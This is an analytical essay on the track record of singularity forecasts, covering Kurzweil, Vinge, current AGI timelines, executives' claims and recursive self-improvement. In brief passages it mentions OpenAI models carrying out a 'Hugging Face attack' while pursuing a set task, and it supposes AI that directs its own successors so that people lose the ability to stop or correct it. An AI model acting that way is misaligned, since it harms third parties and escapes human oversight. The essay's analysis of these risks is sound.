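Kurzweil's forecasts about AI have done better than his forecasts about the body. In the 1980s he expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. In 1999 he forecast speech recognition, automatic captions and translation in ordinary conversation for 2009. These came late, but all were in use by about 2019. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* similarly said that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. This is an informed impression rather than a count of correct forecasts, and it depends on accepting some delay.

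His hardware forecasts were further off. He expected that by 2019 a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 money, or about $6,000 after inflation, would perform 20 million billion calculations a second. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with a version of the Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion, and concludes that he was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. That comparison is too harsh, because an iMac isn't the cheapest way to buy calculations. Five of the best gaming graphics cards of the time together cost about $6,000 and performed roughly 67 trillion, or about 540 trillion with the less precise numbers that AI uses. Even by that last figure, he was wrong by a factor of about 40.

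Most of Kurzweil's clear successes for 2009 were predictions about everyday devices. Portable computers outsold desktops, wireless Internet access was common, and people bought music and books as files. His device predictions for 2019 did badly. He expected screens in glasses and full-body virtual reality to replace ordinary screens. The 2009 predictions mostly extended products that companies were already selling or developing in 1999, whereas the 2019 ones depended on people wanting something quite different.

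In medicine, Kurzweil graded nine of his 11 predictions for 2009 correct and two partially correct. But most of them concern information, such as digital records, remote consultations and computers that help to read scans. His forecasts about repairing the body have done much worse. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years, medical progress would add more than a year to human life expectancy every year, so that people could in principle keep ahead of death. He said it was already adding almost half a year annually, but Luu points out that the figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. US life expectancy rose from 78.7 years in 2011 to 78.8 in 2019. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his forecast date from 2011 to 2029.

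His forecast date for the merger has also slipped. In his 1999 book he expected that by 2029 engineers would have perfected high-bandwidth connections to the brain, and that implants to improve memory and reasoning would be coming onto the market. His 2024 book predicts that brains will be connected to the cloud in the 2030s. Only about 30 people use Neuralink's implant, so the 2029 forecast looks certain to fail.

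A plausible reason for the difference between AI and the body is that cheaper computing directly helps people who write software, and they can release a new program the day it works. A medical treatment has to work in a body that nobody fully understands, and then pass years of trials. Kurzweil assumed that medicine would speed up once it became an information technology, but so far reading genes has sped up much more than curing people has.

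### Why gadgets say little about a singularity

Supporters often cite Kurzweil's record as a reason to trust his date of 2045 for the singularity. Most of his correct predictions are not good evidence for that date, because they would have come true whether or not a singularity was coming.

Suppose a forecast about laptops has a 90% chance of coming true if technology is heading for a singularity and an 85% chance if progress is merely fast. Each success then multiplies the odds in favor of the singularity by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. Ten independent successes would slightly less than double the odds. Two failures would more than cancel out those ten successes, because each failure multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.15, or two-thirds.

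Kurzweil's successes aren't independent, either. Lighter laptops, better phones and larger digital music collections all follow from cheaper chips, so they are closer to one correct forecast than to three. Another commenter on Armstrong's post observed that someone could make a thousand predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, and nearly all of them would be right or wrong together.

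The singularity is also a different kind of prediction from the ones he got right. He predicted gadgets by extending a trend, but on Good's or Vinge's account, the singularity is the point at which the trend changes because machines take over the research. Someone who is good at extending trends may still be unable to predict when one will break. His forecasts that technology would transform something other than computers, such as life expectancy, are more relevant, and they have mostly failed.

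### Vinge's window and the Turing test

Besides his window of 2005 to 2030, Vinge predicted in 1993 that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. The thirty years ended in 2023, and no superhuman intelligence existed. Nobody can check whether the means existed by then until someone builds superhuman intelligence, so the 2030 date is the better test. Defenders could say that the means did exist, since the large language models of 2023 may turn out to have been the right starting point.

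His warning signs have given mixed results. Automation has moved into more skilled work, as he expected on the way to a singularity. But one of his signs that a singularity wasn't coming, hardware leveling off in the early 2000s, also partly appeared, because processor clock speeds leveled off. The iMac Pro that Kurzweil's critic cites ran at 3.2 gigahertz, the same as a Pentium 4 from 2003. Performance per dollar kept rising because engineers ran more processors in parallel, so by that broader measure hardware didn't level off.

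In 2002, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000, with the winnings going to charity, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, the date he gives for human-level AI. Under their rules, three judges each hold two-hour text conversations with the computer and with three people. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer must do at least as well as two of the people.

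Turing's own standard was much lower. In 1950 he predicted that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes. In 2008 a chatbot called Elbot fooled three of 12 judges in an annual competition, one short of that mark. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a harder version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Judges talked to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then had to choose the human. When the program was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, they chose it over the person 73% of the time.

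That result depended on the researchers' instructions to GPT-4.5 to play a young person who knew Internet culture and used slang. Without them, judges chose it as the human 36% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, slightly more often than the more capable GPT-4o. Five minutes of small talk evidently tests style more than intelligence. In two hours, a judge would have time to teach the candidate something new and see whether it remembered, or to notice that it knew more than a person would.

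Even the stricter test leaves room for luck, because it has only three judges. A program with an independent 30% chance of fooling each judge would fool at least two of them in about 22% of tests, although it would still have to do well in the ranking. A program could also exceed people at most intellectual work and still fail, because nobody had trained it to hide its superior abilities. The bet will show whether Kurzweil was right about his chosen milestone, but not whether machines have started to replace researchers.

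Kurzweil has said that if a computer passes the Turing test in 2033 instead of 2029, his vision will still have been essentially right, because his critics thought he was wrong by centuries. That is reasonable in an argument about whether human-level AI is possible this century, but much less so for anyone planning for the years up to 2030, because a four-year delay would push the event past that period.

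### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts differ by more than twenty years, partly because they are about different events. AI Futures, a small research group, forecasts an "automated coder", which it says will exist when an AI company would sooner lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures put his median at about the middle of 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland put his at about the middle of 2030. (A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened.)

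Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, asks two questions about AGI, each with its own list of tests. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record at short-term prediction. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median forecast of an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

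| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, April 2026 | AI is worth more to an AI company than all its human programmers | mid-2028 or mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", July 2026 | one system passes a short Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system", July 2026 | one system passes a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, broad exams and a coding test, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
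| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |

The definitions explain a good part of the gap. An automated coder needs to be good at only one job. The second Metaculus question includes a robot, so progress in software alone can't settle it. The institute's panel has to consider every non-physical occupation, and AI that outperformed professionals in 95 of every 100 would not count. Its median dates leave out cases where AGI doesn't arrive this century. If the chance of arrival before 2100 is 80% and half of that falls before 2050, the experts' overall probability of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%.

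Definitions can't explain all of the spread in these forecasts, because the groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve. All the forecasts in the table came before METR's November report of faster progress at Anthropic, which may have led some of the groups to change theirs. Reaching the milestone under any of these definitions wouldn't by itself fulfill Vinge's forecast, which requires superhuman intelligence, or Kurzweil's, which also requires the merger of humans and machines.

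### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027, takes over AI research during that year and reaches superintelligence by the end of it. They presented the story as one plausible path, and their median dates for some of its events were later than the story's. Unlike most such stories, it included numbers that readers could soon check. It predicted that by the middle of 2025 AI agents would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. The best scores that summer were about 75%.

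Early in 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025. They found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on track. If progress stayed at 65% of the predicted pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive around March 2028 and superintelligence around the middle of 2029, later than in the scenario but still within Vinge's window.

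They graded themselves, as Kurzweil did, but most of the outcomes were public numbers, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. A single year is a weak test, though, because the early part of the scenario mostly continues existing trends, while the explosive part depends on AI speeding up AI research in 2027. A group could predict 2025 almost perfectly and still be wrong about everything after it. Kurzweil's success in predicting laptops is weak evidence for his 2045 forecast for the same reason.

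### When the skeptics were wrong

Skeptics' mistakes are harder to count, because a forecast of "not for a long time" has no date. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is an exception. He made predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel with dates up to 2050, so they can be graded the same way as Kurzweil's. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) began his annual review of them a year later.

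Other skeptics made specific predictions that turned out to be wrong. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone. He thought such a program would need general intelligence and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

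The economist Bryan Caplan had the best record in Luu's comparison, at 100%, mainly from betting against other people's rash predictions. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his economics exams, Caplan bet that no AI would get A's on at least five of six such exams by early 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the next exam less than three months later. Betting against dramatic change works well in most years but fails when such change happens, and a perfect record can hide that weakness.

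Professional forecasters have made similar mistakes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median AI expert said 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by the end of 2025, and the experts 8.6%.

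Mistaken pessimism about AI doesn't show that Kurzweil or Vinge was right, and a failed forecast about virtual reality doesn't show that AI will stall. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined predictions from both optimists and pessimists, including Kurzweil's forecasts and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's early criticism of AI. It concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that almost everyone should state wider ranges.

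The institute says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a good reason to expect its 2050 date to move earlier, but not a reason to move it by ten years just because the superforecasters missed the Olympiad by that much. AI has improved fastest on work whose answers people can check, such as Olympiad problems. The panel's definition of AGI also includes occupations where nobody can check the answers, and none of these failed forecasts shows how quickly AI will master those.

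## Does the word help anyone predict or decide?

Unlike forecasters who argue about AGI, the leaders of AI companies who announce the singularity seldom write down what has to happen for their claim to be true, so readers have to work out what each leader means and what evidence would count against it.

### What AI leaders mean by it

Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. Someone who fell into a large enough black hole would notice nothing unusual while crossing the horizon. That suits Altman's remark that the approach to superintelligence had so far been less weird than it seemed it should be. But it also means nobody can check his claim by looking at everyday life.

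The reasoning behind the metaphor is easier to test. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in Faster, Please!, summarizes it as a set of loops in which AI improves research, which leads to better AI and robots, which build the infrastructure for more powerful AI. According to The Indian Express, Altman also expected AI to produce new scientific insights by 2026 and robots to do physical tasks by 2027. The mathematical results of 2026 support the first prediction. The second is easy to satisfy if a few robots count. A better test of the loop would be whether robots are building a noticeable share of new data centers and chip factories.

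In July 2026 Altman went further and said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Journalists explained this sentence in three ways. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took it to mean that AI can improve itself. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) took it to mean progress too fast for people to predict or control reliably. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, took it to mean AI that surpasses humans.

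The first reading would be wrong if AI's help didn't change how quickly better models arrive, the second if forecasts of next year's AI stayed as accurate as before, and the third if people still did some intellectual work better than any AI.

Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a stricter definition, in which AI would have to escape people's control, set its own goals and sustain itself. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models were still pursuing a task people had set, and OpenAI could shut them down. Jackson's singularity would be an emergency, whereas Altman expects his to be "hugely positive", so they aren't describing the same event.

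Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, closed the main presentation at Google's 2026 developer conference by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." He later told Semafor that he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in" (*DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*). No observation could show this to be wrong. He gave reasons for thinking the era is special, such as AI agents becoming useful and parts of science speeding up, but all of them could be true without a singularity. His belief that AGI will have to understand the physical world is easier to test, because an AI that matched people at nearly all intellectual work after learning only from text would count against it.

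Elon Musk has announced the singularity at least twice. In July he wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances that included the Hugging Face attack. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity," as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*. He didn't say which model he meant or offer any evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

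Musk's November post seems to be about intelligence beyond the human level. If he means what Good meant by an ultraintelligent machine, one intellectual activity that people still do better would refute him. The proof is also weak support for his claim. Alpöge worked on it with Claude, so it doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also reports that one reader answered that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and another that self-driving cars already carry customers. LeCun's example shows that AI isn't better than people at everything. But Good's argument depends only on whether AI could take over AI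 research, and the example has little bearing on that.

Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, took the opposite view. Kiến Thức's *Jensen Huang nói AI đã bước vào kỷ nguyên siêu trí tuệ* reports that in September he said superintelligence was already here if people judge it task by task, citing driving and protein analysis. He also said recursive self-improvement can come from ordinary engineering methods, such as training on AI-generated data.

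Huang dismisses the grander versions of the idea. In Axios's *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he says that "science fiction" shouldn't influence policy. In TechRadar's *'Don't be a doomer'*, he says that no researcher has a reasonable ability to create "god AI", which would fully understand language, molecules, proteins and physics. No person fully understands these things, so an AI could outperform every scientist alive and still not meet that definition. A fairer test of his view would be whether one system beats the best specialists in all four fields.

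### Whether anyone can see past it

If nobody can foresee what happens after the singularity, there is no basis for saying it will be wonderful or terrible. Altman nevertheless calls it "incredible", and has said that a really powerful superintelligence would make climate change fairly easy to address. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, is much gloomier. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports that he expects models to automate all AI research soon and finds it hard to imagine people controlling an AI 1,000 times smarter than they are.

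One defense of the word is that only some things become unpredictable. Chess players can't predict the moves of a much stronger program, because if they could, they could play as well as it does. But they can predict that it will win. In the standard rating system, a program is expected to score about 91% of the available points against an opponent rated 400 points lower, and about 99% against one rated 800 points lower. The result therefore becomes easier to predict as the program gets stronger, even though its moves become harder to predict.

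This defense works in chess because everyone knows the program is trying to win. The same reasoning supports the forecast that a superintelligent AI will achieve its aims, but predicting whether people will like the result also requires knowing what those aims are. Altman's optimism therefore needs a separate argument that AI will pursue what people want, and Wang's fear needs an argument that it may not.

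Some things should stay predictable even if AI becomes superintelligent. Nobody can guess which drug a superintelligent chemist would design, but testing it on patients will still take years. The claim that superintelligence would make only some things unpredictable is much more plausible than Vinge's statement that people must discard their models. It is also less distinctive, because it applies to earlier technologies too. For example, nobody in 1990 could have listed what people would do with the Internet.

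Tracking the errors in one-year forecasts would test the limited claim. If AI is making the world harder to foresee, those errors should grow from year to year, first for AI itself and for fields it has transformed, such as mathematics, and later or not at all for population or the number of new power stations. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad gold medal is one such error, but establishing a trend would require many forecasts over many years.

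Interest rates reflect investors' forecasts of growth. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to pay them more. The economist Basil Halperin told Fortune (2026) that each extra percentage point of growth should add roughly one point to real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, and he attributes part of this to spending on data centers. Nordhaus's threshold of 20% growth would add about 17 or 18 points, so investors don't confidently expect it. They might still think there is a small chance, since a one-in-ten chance would add less than two points, and the rise so far could easily include that.

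### Objections to the word

A word with several meanings lets people defend a modest claim while their audience hears a bolder one. An executive can say "singularity", point to faster coding as evidence, and leave listeners thinking of Kurzweil's merger. The lack of an agreed threshold for the singularity makes this worse. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that on Altman's gradual version, people could treat every new ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Musk treated a cyberattack as such a sign in July and a proof as another in November. Saying "superintelligence" instead doesn't help, because researchers have no agreed threshold for that either.

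Critics also suspect that talk of the singularity is salesmanship. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says many of Altman's statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than serious thought about the future, and cites his essay as an example. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Altman for publishing his views but complains that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine. Hassabis's remark came after more than two hours of product announcements.

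Commercial motives are a reason to ask for better evidence, but they don't show that a claim is false. People who call fears about AI exaggerated can have commercial motives too. Huang had a financial reason to do so, because rules that slowed AI could reduce Nvidia's sales. The company had revenue of $116 billion in its latest quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO*.

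A different objection is that belief in the singularity works like a religion. The science journalist John Horgan (2025) says in *The Singularity Cult* that believers are too smart to worship God, so they worship technology and hope it will let them live forever. He thought the movement was a harmless joke when he debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit. He came to take it seriously because ChatGPT surprised him and because technology billionaires became friends with President Trump.

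Horgan relies partly on *More Everything Forever*, a book by Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics. Becker examines whether superintelligence, immortality and space colonization are feasible and what their supporters want from them. Horgan concludes that the movement is a product of capitalism and uses a promised future to excuse present harm. He cites Altman's remark about climate change as an example, because AI data centers already use huge amounts of energy.

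The comparison with religion fits Kurzweil's hopes for his own survival quite well, but it fits Good's argument badly, because Good offered steps that people can check one by one and warned that the machine might not be docile. People who want something to be true for religious reasons can still be right. Horgan's evidence about science is more relevant. He says there have been no breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness since 2008, which is too strong for cancer, because drugs that help the immune system attack tumors now keep many patients with advanced melanoma alive for years. But he is right that faster computers haven't brought similar progress across medicine.

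### What people who took it seriously got right

The idea of a singularity led people to think about AI that improves AI long before there was any to study. Altman recalls that a decade ago he and his colleagues discussed it over lunch "in a very not-serious way". *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026 by the AI policy research group GovAI, urges heads of government to prepare for years of AI progress happening in months or less. Its many authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed modern neural networks, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

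Dean Ball, a policy writer who recently joined OpenAI, accepts part of this defense, although he opposes many of the policies that worried people propose. He writes in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that those who fear recursive self-improvement "have gotten an awful lot about AI right so far". This is an impression, since he doesn't count their predictions or list their mistakes. The credit also belongs mainly to the claim about self-improving machines, which GovAI makes in its summary without mentioning a singularity, the merger or a limit to prediction.

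### Weak recursion, strong recursion and thresholds

Ball prefers to divide recursive self-improvement into two kinds. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input for making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railroads carried the materials for new railroads. In strong recursion, a technology plans and develops its successor on its own. Ball thinks this has never happened, even with people, who teach their children but don't design better brains for them.

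He sees ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. One of his arguments is doubtful. He suspects that people specified the "well-specified tasks" in METR's finding about Anthropic, but METR was describing the kind of task on which it measured the models' progress, which doesn't show who directs the research. METR's interviews support him better, since they suggest that most of the speed-up comes from AI that assists researchers.

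The distinction is useful because it separates two problems. If an AI controls the development of its successors, people may lose the ability to stop or correct it, even if it works slowly. Ball wants laws worldwide to prevent this, but he doesn't want governments to ban weak recursion, which also helps companies monitor their systems and study their safety.

Ball's labels, weak and strong recursion, describe how independent the AI is, which in Burtsev's model doesn't determine whether progress amplifies itself. Ball expects that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year or so than anyone has seen. A government that watched only for strong recursion could miss this, so it would also need a measure of pace, such as whether acceleration is self-sustaining in Cunningham and colleagues' sense. The labels also leave a wide middle ground, such as when AI does 90% of the research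 and people approve the results without understanding them.

AI companies' safety policies contain thresholds that come closer to a measurement. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set one of its highest thresholds for self-improvement at a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to Hyperdimensional, Anthropic told potential investors a few days before METR's report came out that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

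That statement appeared in a filing for a share sale, where US law can hold a company liable for misleading investors. Nobody could enforce a statement that the singularity may be imminent. The thresholds have weaknesses too, because the companies write them, can revise them, and usually decide for themselves whether they have met them. Separating AI's contribution from other causes is also hard, as METR found even with access to Anthropic's records.

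### Three decisions before 2030

The table lists what three kinds of people could watch under each description. It includes Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology because two of the three decisions depend heavily on how quickly organizations adopt AI.

| Description | Government writing reporting rules | Firm planning its staff | Student choosing training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The singularity | no definite event | no definite event | no definite event |
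| Weak recursion | how much AI research relies on AI, and the pace of progress | whether models improve faster than the plan assumed | how fast AI improves at the work the course leads to |
| Strong recursion | whether people can still direct and stop the research | little | little |
| Company thresholds | when a company meets one, and who checked | a reason to review the plan early | a reason to reconsider long courses |
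| Normal technology | accidents, and use in dangerous fields | cost and errors in the firm's own work | whether employers still hire beginners |

A government can't require companies to report the singularity, because two honest companies could disagree about whether it had happened. But it can require them to report what GovAI lists: how much AI research is automated, how fast capabilities are improving, how they divide their research spending, and where AI influences high-stakes research decisions. Ball supports putting outside evaluators inside the companies and reporting incidents that harmed no one.

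The pace also affects how often companies should report. If a company moves five times as fast as it used to, a yearly report covers five years of progress at the old pace. For each report to cover six months of progress at the old pace, the company would have to report about every five weeks. A rule could therefore start with a report every six months and shorten the interval automatically as the measured pace rises.

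A firm that employs 100 people to handle insurance claims needs to know when AI can do that work reliably and at what cost. Believing in the singularity might lead it to dismiss them now, before it has any evidence about how AI handles its own claims. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and the firm doesn't replace them, it will have 73 after three years without dismissing anyone. It can stop hiring when its own trials go well and start again if they go badly. But if it hires no beginners, it will later lack experienced staff to handle the cases AI gets wrong. If AI reaches a threshold set by an AI company, or the pace of progress jumps, the firm would have good reason to run the trials every few months instead of once a year.

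Suppose a student is choosing between two courses of the same length and cost, and thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will make every qualification worthless by the end of 2032. The student can ignore that possibility when choosing, because both courses would then be worth nothing. The choice depends on which skills would keep their value in the other 70% of cases, and the word "singularity" doesn't help the student work that out.

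The 30% does matter if the courses differ in length. A two-year course starting in autumn 2027 leaves about three years of earnings before the end of 2032, and a six-year course leaves none. A student who takes the possibility seriously therefore has a reason to prefer training that is short, cheap or enjoyable in itself, or that gives a usable qualification after each stage. When choosing among those courses, it makes sense to look at how well AI already does the work and how many beginners employers hired last year, and to check both again before paying for the next stage.
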